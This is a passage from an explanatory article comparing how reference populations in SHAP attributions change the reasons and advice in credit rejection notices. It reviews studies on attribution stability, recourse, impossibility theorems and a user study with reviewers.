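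The main reason differed between the two explanations for 32% of applicants. The rest of the order changed too. The median rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. With six groups, the correlation is about this size if, for example, two groups each fall two places and the other four each rise one.

Changing the model had much less effect than changing the references. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the random references but replaced the trained model with the true formula for default, the main reason changed for 6.8% of applicants. Training the model with a different software library changed it for 3% to 6%. Choosing similar references changed the main reason nearly five times as often as using the true formula did. The difference would probably be smaller for a real lender, because the model in the simulation ranked applicants by risk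 almost as well as the true formula did.

Most of these changes do not show up in the overall shares of each reason. Delinquency was the main reason for 57% of applicants with random references and 51% with similar ones, while revolving credit rose from 26% to 33%. Between the two sets of references, 11% of applicants moved from delinquency to revolving credit and 5% moved the other way. These moves partly cancelled out, so a validator who compared only the overall shares would see a shift of six or seven points.

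The applicant described earlier, whose main reason moved from delinquency to credit use, shows how the more common change happens. The table's attributions are in log odds, and a positive number counts against the applicant.

| | Applicant | Random passing references | Similar passing references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Revolving limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
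| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attribution for delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution for revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap, all six groups | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The total gap is almost the same in both comparisons, so the choice of references affected only how the calculation divided it among the features. About half of the random references had no late accounts, while the applicant had a serious delinquency. Every similar reference had at least one late account, which cut the attribution for delinquency to a third. The similar references also had about the same credit limit as the applicant but used half as much of it, so revolving credit became the main reason for the gap.

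Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was the largest of its kind. In each dataset, about 45 applicants had the same kind of change, and on average they show a milder version of the pattern. They had 1.22 late accounts and used 59% of their limits. Their random references had 0.61 late accounts and used 53%, while their similar references had 1.02 and used 38%. The similar references found by the search were therefore closer to these applicants than the random ones in late accounts, but further from them in credit use.

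The similar references may have hidden this applicant's more serious problem because they had it too. Sudjianto and Burakov also calculated how much each group of features raised the log odds of default, given the rest of the record. The applicant's delinquency raised them by 2.01 and revolving credit by 1.05. These numbers measure default risk rather than distance to a passing score, so they don't determine which reason the lender should give, but they make it hard to regard the delinquency as secondary.

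The simulation also contains effects that a real lender might never see. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet file age counted against the applicant by 0.40 in the comparison with random references, because the formula for default treats a young file as an advantage when credit use is high. Sudjianto and Burakov built in that effect to test their methods and do not present it as a fact about lending.

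They then applied the method to real home-equity records from the credit-scoring company FICO. After removing people with no credit bureau information, they had 9,443 records, which they split at random in ten ways. They set a cutoff that accepted half the applicants and compared each rejected applicant with 30 people who had narrowly passed. Delinquency was the main reason for 39% of rejections, revolving credit for 32% and the age of the file for 20%.

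They did not report how often the main reason changed between random and similar references on these records, which would have been a weak test anyway. The passing bands were so small that a random set of 30 people would, on average, share between 39% and 67% of its members with the set of similar people. The 32% figure comes from one simulated population, and no result on real applicants yet supports or contradicts it.

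### Measuring whether the advice is cheaper to follow

A new main reason helps an applicant if acting on it takes less effort than acting on the old one. Albini and colleagues tested this for CF-SHAP, their method, which uses an applicant's nearest accepted neighbours as references. Their measure, counterfactual-ability, is the effort required by the easiest successful change a person would find by following an explanation, with the sign reversed so that higher scores are better.

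To calculate it, they had to assume how people act on what they read. Their main tests used five assumptions.

1. A person moves each feature in the direction that comes with the explanation.
2. A person changes only features that count against them.
3. Among these, a person changes only the $k$ features with the largest attributions.
4. The cost of a change is the share of the population that the person overtakes, added up over the features.
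5. A person divides the effort among the chosen features at random.

For each chosen feature $i$, the simulated person moves from $x_i$ to a new value $x'_i$ that satisfies

$$Q_i(x'_i) = Q_i(x_i) + \lambda\, r_i\, \tau_i.$$

As before, $Q_i$ converts a value to its quantile in the training data, and $\tau_i$ is +1 for "raise" or −1 for "lower". The random number $r_i$, between 0 and 1, is the share of effort that goes into this feature, and $\lambda$ is the total effort. All other features stay the same. The calculation looks for the successful change with the lowest cost along this line,

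$$c(x, x') = \sum_i \bigl|Q_i(x'_i) - Q_i(x_i)\bigr|.$$

In the loan example, CF-SHAP with three neighbours identified utilisation as the rejected applicant's main disadvantage, while the comparison with people who barely passed identified account age. If the applicant changes only one feature, they can either cut utilisation from 60% to 40% or hold the account for four more years. Suppose 20% of applicants have a utilisation between 40% and 60%, and 30% have accounts between six and ten years old. Measured by the share of applicants between the old and new values, the changes are 0.20 and 0.30, so CF-SHAP does better because it points to the smaller change.

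But if only 15% of applicants had accounts in that range, the longer wait would score 0.15 and CF-SHAP would lose the comparison, even though the applicant would still have to wait four years. The measure counts how many people the applicant passes, which may have little to do with the time, money or trouble involved.

Some explanations never lead to acceptance, however far the person moves along the line, so their cost is infinite. Because infinite costs cannot be averaged, Albini and colleagues used the net win rate, which is the percentage of people for whom CF-SHAP's advice has the lower cost minus the percentage for whom it has the higher cost.

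### CF-SHAP against a fixed population

The tests used a separate tree model for each of three public datasets. Two were lending datasets, the FICO home-equity records with 23 features and more than 1.3 million Lending Club loans with 20. For the third, the model predicted the quality of wines from 11 chemical measurements. The plan was to explain 4,000 rejected cases in each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer. The home-equity and wine test sets could not supply 4,000 rejected cases, because they contained only 2,962 and 1,470 cases, including accepted ones.

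CF-SHAP used 100 neighbours for each case. Its competitors used 100 references drawn from one of the three common fixed populations described earlier. The hardest of these populations to beat was the cases the model accepted, and the table gives CF-SHAP's net win rates against it.

| Features changed | Home equity | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −7.8% | +7.9% |
| 2 | +3.7% | +1.6% | +15.3% |
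| 3 | +6.3% | +5.0% | +15.2% |
| 4 | +5.1% | +9.8% | +12.0% |
| 5 | +6.4% | +17.1% | +9.7% |

Albini and colleagues' conclusion that CF-SHAP beats the fixed populations on all three datasets holds only when people change two or more features. When they change only one, CF-SHAP does worse on both credit datasets and better only on the wine dataset, which involves no decisions about people. On these figures, someone who reads a rejection notice and works on the first reason listed would do slightly better with an explanation based on the fixed population.

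The wins on credit data are also modest. If there were no ties, a net win rate of +6.4% would mean that CF-SHAP's advice took less effort to follow for about 53% of people and more for 47%. The best result for a loan dataset, +17.1%, would mean about 59% and 41%. But two explanations that name the same features and directions lead to the same change, and so tie. The split may therefore be more lopsided among people whose advice differed. A net win rate also doesn't measure how much effort the better advice saved.

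Changing the number of neighbours shows how closely the comparison should be tailored to the person. The next table gives the net win rates against the same fixed population when one feature is changed and when five are.

| Neighbours | Home equity: one, five | Lending Club: one, five | Wine: one, five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6%, −31.7% | −28.0%, +8.0% | −0.4%, +8.5% |
| 10 | −1.9%, +5.3% | −14.0%, +21.6% | +9.6%, +19.1% |
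| 100 | −1.0%, +6.4% | −7.8%, +17.1% | +7.9%, +9.7% |
| 1,000 | −0.7%, +3.7% | −1.2%, +7.7% | +0.7%, −37.0% |

Using a single neighbour as the reference usually works badly. For Lending Club borrowers who changed one feature, CF-SHAP's losses shrank steadily as it used more neighbours, which made its references more like the fixed population. Tailoring the references made the advice worse for these borrowers but improved it for those who changed five features, for whom ten neighbours worked best.

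Albini and colleagues also checked whether the changed cases were plausible by measuring how close they were to their five nearest neighbours in the data. CF-SHAP did better than every fixed population on all three datasets. This matters because advice that leads to a combination of features nobody has may be impossible to follow. The result is also expected, since CF-SHAP uses nearby members of the same dataset as references.

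### Other possible causes of the wins

CF-SHAP and its competitors differed both in their references and in how they decided which way each feature should change. Under the first assumption, the simulated person needs to know whether to raise or lower each feature. CF-SHAP took this direction from the person's own neighbours. The methods with fixed populations used one direction per feature for everybody, taken from the correlation between the feature and the recorded outcome in the training data. For example, if higher incomes were correlated with fewer defaults overall, everyone whose income counted against them would try to raise it. CF-SHAP could therefore win because of better references, better directions or both.

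The wine results suggest that directions matter a lot. If the references were the only difference, the net win rate should approach zero as the number of neighbours grows and the two reference populations converge. Between 100 and 1,000 neighbours, it moved closer to zero on both credit datasets. On wine, it fell to −37.0% with five changed features, even though the 1,000 neighbours made up at least 29% of the training wines and a larger share of the accepted ones.

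Albini and colleagues say that using more than 100 neighbours brings no improvement because the explanation becomes less tailored. But a less tailored explanation should only lose its advantage over a fixed population, not fall 37 points behind. The most likely cause is the direction of change. The changes CF-SHAP suggests move each case towards the average of its references, and the average of 1,000 varied wines can be a poor guide to what would make the model accept a particular one. At 100 neighbours the local directions may help or hurt, and the published figures do not show which. Using the same directions for both kinds of references would test this.

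The experiments are also limited by their use of simulated people. Albini and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of predicting how users respond to explanations. They repeated the tests with people who put more effort into features with larger attributions, and with a different formula for cost, and the results were similar. But even in these variations, each simulated person picks a few features and moves all of them in a straight line until the model's decision becomes favorable. A real borrower might change one thing, reapply, and then try another.

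### Random draws from the same population

A lender that uses a fixed population usually works with a random sample of it, and two samples from the same population can give different explanations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call such differences explanation multiplicity. In their opening example, a model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

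That applicant was an extreme case. No feature ranked in the applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the typical applicant in the same dataset had three features that ranked there in at least four. To find out how common the problem is, Hwang and colleagues explained every case in several test sets five times, with a new random draw of 100 references each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows the results for a neural network designed for tabular data. The last dataset, Give Me Some Credit, is used to predict serious delinquency within two years.

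| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, two draws from the same population disagreed about the main reason more often than random and similar references did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, although the attributions changed very little in size. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had small and nearly equal attributions, so slight errors could reorder them. Only 6.7% of people in this dataset became seriously delinquent, and the experiment covered everyone in the test set, not only those a lender would reject. The disagreement rate might be lower among rejected applicants if they tend to have one or two large disadvantages.

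The choice of coalitions may also have contributed to the variation, along with the random draw of references. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions. The software evaluated at most 1,024 of them, and the researchers could not fully control which ones it picked. This problem does not affect Give Me Some Credit, whose ten features form exactly 1,024 coalitions. Retraining the model can also reorder the features. It generally had more effect than a new draw of references on the two small datasets in the table, and less on Give Me Some Credit.

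Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, found much better agreement in a test on a neural network that recognised handwritten digits from 64-pixel images. Hentschel drew 100 training images as references and repeated the draw 1,000 times, keeping everything else the same, including the choice of coalitions. Attributions typically differed between draws by about 10% of their usual size, and the rank correlation was 0.96. On average, two draws agreed on about 92% of the ten most important pixels. Someone looking at a picture of those pixels would barely notice the difference, whereas a rejected applicant would notice being given a different main reason.

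A simpler model of Hentschel's shows where the error comes from. Its output is $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attribution for $x_2$ is the case's value of $x_2$ minus the references' average. With $n$ random references, that average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.1 for the 101 references in the test. The typical attribution was about 0.8 in size, so the expected error is around 12%, and repeated draws gave 12.6%.

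The same rule shows how sampling error differs from a change of population. Suppose account ages in the loan example have a standard deviation of four years. The average of 100 random applicants would typically differ from the true average by 0.4 years, which would shift the attribution for account age by 4 points. With 1,600 applicants, the error would shrink to 1 point. Replacing all applicants with accepted applicants changed the same attribution by 70 points, and a larger sample would only measure that difference more precisely.

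In the study by Hwang and colleagues, larger samples reduced disagreement, as expected. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 references to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, the disagreement practically disappeared when they used all 313 training cases. But larger samples take more computing time, and explaining the 9,000 cases once with 100 references had already taken about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

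Remedies that need less computation work less well. A technique that selects 100 especially representative rows reduced disagreement about the top feature on Give Me Some Credit only from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the population with the centres of 100 clusters made the explanations much more consistent, but it also changed what each person was compared against. For a decision tree trained on the same data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% for random draws of 100 rows. A developer who judged the methods by consistency alone would choose the clusters and get nearly the same explanation every time, but its top three features would usually differ from those the full training set gives.

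Sampling error makes both of the earlier experiments harder to interpret. The CF-SHAP tests used random samples of 100 to represent the fixed populations, but searched the whole training set to find neighbours in the home-equity and wine data. Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come from noise in the explanations it was compared with. A larger sample of the accepted cases would have made the comparison fairer.

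In the credit simulation, each explanation with random references used only 50 people. Sudjianto and Burakov did not report how often a second random draw would have changed the main reason, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the 32% is noise. Their figures suggest that it is not all noise. For the 11% of applicants whose main reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit, the random references averaged 0.61 late accounts, almost the same as the 0.62 for random references in general, so unusually clean draws do not explain these changes. For the other 21%, the main reason changed in other ways, and separating the effect of similarity from chance would require repeated draws.

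## Why an attribution does not say what to change

The applicant in the loan example scored 290 and needs 330. Any one of three changes would add the missing 40 points: holding the account for four more years, cutting utilisation from 60% to 40%, or earning $40,000 more a year. When the applicant is compared with all accepted applicants, account age and utilisation tie as the main reasons for the rejection, at −60 each. But the applicant may be able to pay down a credit card within months, and can only wait for the account to age.

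A comparison with similar accepted applicants is more useful, because it leaves utilisation as the only reason. But the applicant cannot learn from it that a 20-point cut is enough, since the −50 reflects the 25 points that separate the applicant from the references. Nor can the applicant learn that a higher income would also work, since income has an attribution of +5. Better references narrow the gap between explanation and action, but four obstacles remain:

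- The person may be unable to change the feature.
- The attribution gives neither the direction nor the size of the change needed.
- Changing one feature may change others.
- Changing the named feature alone may never be enough.

### Features the applicant can act on

A lender could leave unchangeable features out of its advice, but it would have to know which ones they are. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish degrees of control. People cannot change their race. They can act directly on their bank balance, but only indirectly on their credit score, which may rise when they save more.

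How much time the applicant has also matters. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, this person might as well wait. Someone who needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job should focus on income instead. The lender's file doesn't show how soon the applicant needs the loan or whether they have a better job offer.

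Barocas and colleagues criticise both the principal reasons that US lenders give and counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have led to acceptance. The two official methods for choosing principal reasons compare the applicant with an average instead of the approval threshold, so they tend to pick out large weaknesses rather than small shortfalls that the applicant could easily fix.

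Counterfactual explanations do start from the threshold, but finding the smallest change requires a common scale for years, dollars and percentages. Developers usually take that scale from the training data. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. The quantile scale that Albini and colleagues used to build and test CF-SHAP has the same problem. No scale of this kind measures what a particular person would give up to make a change. An applicant who plans to change jobs for better health insurance should probably not stay in their current job to improve a credit score.

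### Direction and size

A single-reference attribution depends only on the model's output at the person's values, the reference's values and mixtures of the two, so it contains no information about values in between or beyond. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant who sees "length of employment" on a notice cannot tell whether it was too short or too long. CF-SHAP's derived trend gives a direction, but an applicant who follows it can still stop too early or go too far.

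Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found such cases in a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at a utilisation below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting it to 66% would have worked but cutting it to 55% would have failed. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could have got the loan by changing income alone, but only by earning at least $581 less, whereas almost anyone who saw "monthly income" on a rejection notice would try to earn more.

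### Changes that affect other features

Suppose the loan applicant owes $6,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, so utilisation is 60%. A second card with a $5,000 limit would lower utilisation to 40% without any repayment, but if the lender averages account age over all accounts, the new card would also cut account age from six years to three. The applicant would then gain 40 points, lose 30 and end up with 300, although a reader of the attributions might have expected the second card to be enough.

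Side effects can also help the applicant. In an example by Karimi and colleagues, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and approves anyone whose total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of only $200,000. If the lender treats the features as independent, it would advise raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which adds another $15,000 to the total. The applicant then needs a raise of only $10,000 instead of $25,000.

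To find such effects, Karimi and colleagues use a causal model, which describes how each feature depends on others. If the person does not act on feature $i$, its value after the person has acted on other features is

$$x_i' = x_i + f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i') - f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the features that directly influence feature $i$, $f_i$ describes that influence, and a prime marks the new values. For the bank balance, $f_i$ is 30% of salary. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that differ in a counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual if and only if those features influence no others. If they do influence others, the person would have to keep the other features from changing, for instance by getting a raise and saving none of it.

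In a test of the causal method on the German Credit data, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man implied waiting six years before applying again. Under the causal method, he would apply the next year for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42% less effort by the study's measure. Across 50 rejected applicants, counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort than causal advice for one type of model and 65% more for another.

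The causal method cannot do worse in this comparison, because it searches for the action that takes the least effort under the same causal model that determines the outcome. The figures therefore measure how much a lender could gain from knowing the true causal relations, but lenders seldom know them. Karimi and colleagues had to assume which features influence which, and that no hidden factor affects several of them. Choosing other references for the attribution would not supply this knowledge, because the link between salary and savings is not part of the model being explained.

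### When no single change is enough

The moving company hires only men who lift well. When a rejected woman who lifts poorly is compared with the accepted applicants, her sex and her lifting each get an attribution of −0.5. The accepted applicants are all men who lift well, so the result is the same whether she is compared with a fixed population of them or only with her nearest neighbours among them. Lifting seems to be the reason she can do something about, but the model would still reject her if she learned to lift well.

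A lender can end up with a model like this without intending to. In an example by Cheon and colleagues, a model uses only whether an applicant is at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Of the people under 60 with that much saved, 30 out of 40 repaid their loans, while in each of the other three groups most did not. The most accurate model accepts only that first group, so nobody aged 60 or over can get a loan, however much they save.

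### How often the stated reasons would help

To find reasons that would help, Cheon and colleagues score each feature by how often changing it works. Let $A_j(x)$ be the set of feasible changes to feature $j$ for person $x$, including any known side effects on other features. The responsiveness score is the chance that a random change from this set leads to acceptance:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(\text{the model accepts } x + a \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\bigr).$$

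In one example, an applicant has three loans. The model would accept the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to acceptance, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

When a feature has few possible values, the software lists every feasible change and runs the model on each result. Otherwise it draws feasible changes at random, 500 per feature in one test. If a feature's true score were 1%, the chance of finding no successful change in a sample of 500 would be less than 1%.

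The main experiment used simplified versions of three credit datasets: 5,842 home-equity records, 1,000 records from German Credit and 120,268 from Give Me Some Credit. For each rejected person, the researchers listed the four features that scored highest under SHAP, as a lender might in an adverse action notice. They did the same with LIME, another popular attribution method, which fits a simple model to the lender's model using inputs similar to the person's. They use the term "reasons without recourse" for notices that don't show the person a way to get approved.

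The first column of figures below gives the percentage of rejected people for whom no change to a single feature would have worked. The other columns give the percentage of notices in which no change to a single listed feature would have worked.

| Data and model | No single change works | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 59.0 | 77.3 | 70.3 | 92.7 |
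| Home equity, decision trees | 74.7 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 93.2 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 25.8 | 100.0 | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| German Credit, decision trees | 31.8 | 99.1 | 67.3 | 100.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6 | 46.8 | 33.1 | 65.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, decision trees | 24.0 | 43.3 | 30.6 | 41.8 |

No method's failure rate can fall below the figure in the first column, because no method can list a helpful feature when there is none. In the first row, SHAP's notices failed 77.3% of the time, but 59 of those percentage points were unavoidable, because 22.2% of rejected people could not have been accepted whatever they changed and another 36.8% would have had to change several features at once. On German Credit, most of the failures come from SHAP's ranking. The researchers treated 27 of the dataset's 36 features as unchangeable, and leaving those out of the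 notices reduced failures considerably.

A different reference population could reduce only the failures above the floor. Cheon and colleagues did not test person-specific references such as CF-SHAP's, so their figures don't show how much those would help.

One applicant for whom a better list existed was in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The four features with the highest SHAP values included age and credit utilisation, but changing any of the four would have achieved nothing. Only changes to two other features, monthly income and having several credit lines, would have worked, and having several credit lines scored 1.

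When the researchers kept this dataset's continuous features instead of simplifying them, income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's notices, but changing it could lead to acceptance in only about a fifth of those. Fewer than 7% of notices included even one feature for which a change could lead to acceptance, kept working beyond some point, and went in the direction people would expect. No notice consisted entirely of such features.

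The score is also flawed because it treats all feasible changes as equally likely, however hard they are. Suppose the loan applicant's utilisation can take any whole percentage and the account can age by one to ten years. Then 41 of the 100 possible changes to utilisation lead to acceptance, compared with seven of the ten for account age. Account age gets the higher score, although the applicant would have to wait at least four years. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by their difficulty when a lender knows it. A score of zero is safer to rely on than a high one, because the obstacles a real applicant faces can only remove options.

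### Limits that better references do not remove

Responsiveness scores come from running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, the same information can't be recovered from attributions. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for the efficiency condition. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

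Suppose a reader uses a feature's attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as that feature increases a little. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct answer that the reader can guarantee for every model in which the score rises, and $b$ the same for every model in which it falls. The theorem then states that

$$a + b \le 1.$$

A coin flip, with $a = b = 0.5$, does equally well. The result requires that some references have values of the feature outside the range the reader is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave differently near the person than further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement, but linear models do not.

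A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose utilisation is the only feature, an applicant at 60% scores 290, and the references, all at 35%, score 335. In one model, the score rises steadily as utilisation falls, reaching 308 at 50%. In another, it first drops to 280 at 50% and then rises to 335. Utilisation gets an attribution of −45 in both models, but cutting it to 50% raises the applicant's score in the first and lowers it in the second.

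The references in this example could be the applicant's nearest accepted neighbours, so choosing references for each person does not solve the problem. The theorem assumes that the references stay the same when the model changes, and CF-SHAP's may not. But if the two models differ only between 35% and 60%, and nobody in the data falls in that range, CF-SHAP finds the same neighbours for both. The theorem may not apply when the references are very close to the applicant, but that does not guarantee that the attribution will succeed.

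The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person sometimes did much better on tabular data. But the researchers treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That rule fails in the loan example, where income has an attribution of −20 points relative to all accepted applicants, yet earning more raises the score. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, which holds however the attributions are interpreted.

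Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. A lender could rerun the model with the loan applicant's utilisation lowered one point at a time, and would reach 330 on the twentieth run. Examining many features together takes far more runs, about 20,000 in one of their examples with ten features.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for any reasonable definition of a better outcome, there are models for which no attribution method can meet two reasonable demands at once. The first is that the attributions point towards a better outcome whenever a person can reach one. The second is that they are robust, meaning that a tiny difference between two people never causes a jump in the attributions.

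The earlier model that accepts short and long loans but rejects those in between shows the conflict. Suppose it accepts loans of up to one year or at least five years, and applicants can change the length by up to two and a half years. Someone who wants a two-year loan has to shorten it, and someone who wants a four-year loan has to lengthen it. If the advice is a number, negative for "shorten" and positive for "lengthen", and it changes without jumps as the requested length increases, it must be zero somewhere between two and four years. An applicant who wants a loan of that length gets no advice, although they could reach an accepted loan.

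Person-specific references do not help here, because the theorem covers every attribution method, however it picks its references. If the reference is the single nearest accepted loan, its term jumps from one year to five when the requested term passes the three-year midpoint. Averaging over neighbours on both sides avoids the jump, but gives an applicant who wants three years no direction in which to change the term.

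Fokkema and colleagues prove that an attribution can be both helpful to the applicant and robust when the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted. The lender's formula in the loan example meets this condition. For models that don't, they would put helping the applicant ahead of robustness, and they suggest listing several options instead of one. The person who wants a three-year loan could then see both ways to qualify.

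*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in different orders, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. An applicant who spends a year addressing the top reason may therefore be judged by a retrained model whose top reason is different.

### Why unchangeable features still matter

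Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values are a natural fit for helping people get a better decision, but explanations have other purposes too. Barocas and colleagues distinguish guidance about what to do next from justification, which tells applicants what counted against them because they have a right to know. Guidance should favour features that are easy to change, while a justification may have to name features that nobody can change.

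If a notice listed only features that people could change to get a better decision, it would give no reason to the woman rejected by the moving company. Learning to lift would not get her hired, and the procedure would treat her sex as unchangeable, so both features score zero. Cheon and colleagues would withhold the explanation in such a case and alert developers or regulators. An attribution of −0.5 for being a woman would give her grounds to complain herself. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations can likewise conceal that a decision was based on race, and make applicants believe the outcome was under their control. They find this especially worrying in US lending, where the duty to give reasons comes from an anti-discrimination law.

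Unchangeable features also matter when the record is wrong. A list of useful changes would omit a bankruptcy because nobody can undo one, but an applicant who never went bankrupt needs to see that entry to dispute it.

Cheon and colleagues recognise these purposes and reply that discrimination has its own remedies, such as audits. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) offer an auditing tool that summarises which changes would lead to acceptance for different groups. An auditor can then see, for example, whether applicants of one race have to do more than others. Participants in their user study used the summaries to detect bias effectively. Such an audit may lead a lender to fix its model, but it does not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

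A lender could serve both purposes by giving the attribution and the advice separately. It could tell a rejected applicant that account age and utilisation make up most of the gap from accepted applicants, then add that a utilisation of 40% would have been enough for approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends, in many situations, offering several such options, which would let applicants choose the one that suits them. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist, because enough options would reveal the model. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so an applicant could make the stated change and still be rejected. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to prevent this by having the law treat the stated change as a promise, which the lender must honour even if its model has changed.

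## What people do with attributions built on different references

Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on simulated people who did exactly what the explanation implied. Real people may misunderstand an attribution or trust it too much, so a better comparison group helps them only if it changes what they believe or do. Few studies with real people vary the comparison group, and most instead compare one kind of explanation with another.

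### Eight versions on the same screen

In April 2026, researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto published *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, which varied the reference and kept everything else on the reader's screen the same. Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets covering loans, home-equity credit, income, maternal health and real card payments. They decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

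The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Each participant saw several versions in random order without knowing which was which, and reviewed some cases with no explanation.

Five of the eight versions used a fixed reference: all zeros, the mean of every feature, a uniform distribution, a random sample of the population, or a population with each feature drawn separately. A sixth used conditional Shapley values. The last two compared the case with a chosen outcome. One searched for counterfactuals for each case, as CF-SHAP does, but with a different technique. The other used cases whose model scores fell within a chosen range, much as a lender might use a fixed population of accepted applicants.

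| Reference | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Mean of every feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniform distribution | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Random sample of the population | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
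| Counterfactuals for the case | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Cases in a chosen score range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

The first three columns of figures are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are measured relative to giving no explanation, and clarity relative to the average explanation. If the average explanation had a 50% chance of being rated "clear", an explanation with a ratio of 1.52 would have a 60% chance and one with a ratio of 0.68 would have a 40% chance.

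No version reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but the estimates are rough. For the version with each feature drawn separately, the data are compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The quality of the model's own score mattered much more, and reviewers did far worse when that score was further from the truth. Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that also found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

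Confidence rose most with conditional values, counterfactuals and the mean. The researchers see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry, but the published results don't show that reviewers followed wrong scores more often, which would be more direct evidence.

The clearest version drew each feature's value separately, although this produces many impossible combinations of values. The version with a chosen score range did best on several automatic measures of quality, including how few features account for most of the attribution, but reviewers tended to find it confusing. Counterfactual references were clearer than that version, but hardly clearer than a random sample of the population.

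The last column of the table makes the results for counterfactuals harder to interpret. To save time, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions instead of calculating them for each case. For counterfactuals, the network's top feature matched the full calculation's only 53% of the time. The second-lowest match was 63%, for conditional values. So the two versions that raised confidence most also gave the wrong main reason most often, by their own definition.

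The reviewers also could not tell which group each chart compared the case with. A sentence such as "Age value of 70 is high" doesn't name a group, and the screen showed each feature's distribution in the dataset whichever reference the chart used. The audit therefore could not test Albini and colleagues' idea that a group of similar customers is easier to picture.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. All of them were judging other people's cases. A rejected applicant already knows the decision and wants to understand it, find a mistake in the file or get a better result next time. An explanation that is useless for the participants' task could still help an applicant do any of these.

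### Do readers notice the comparison?

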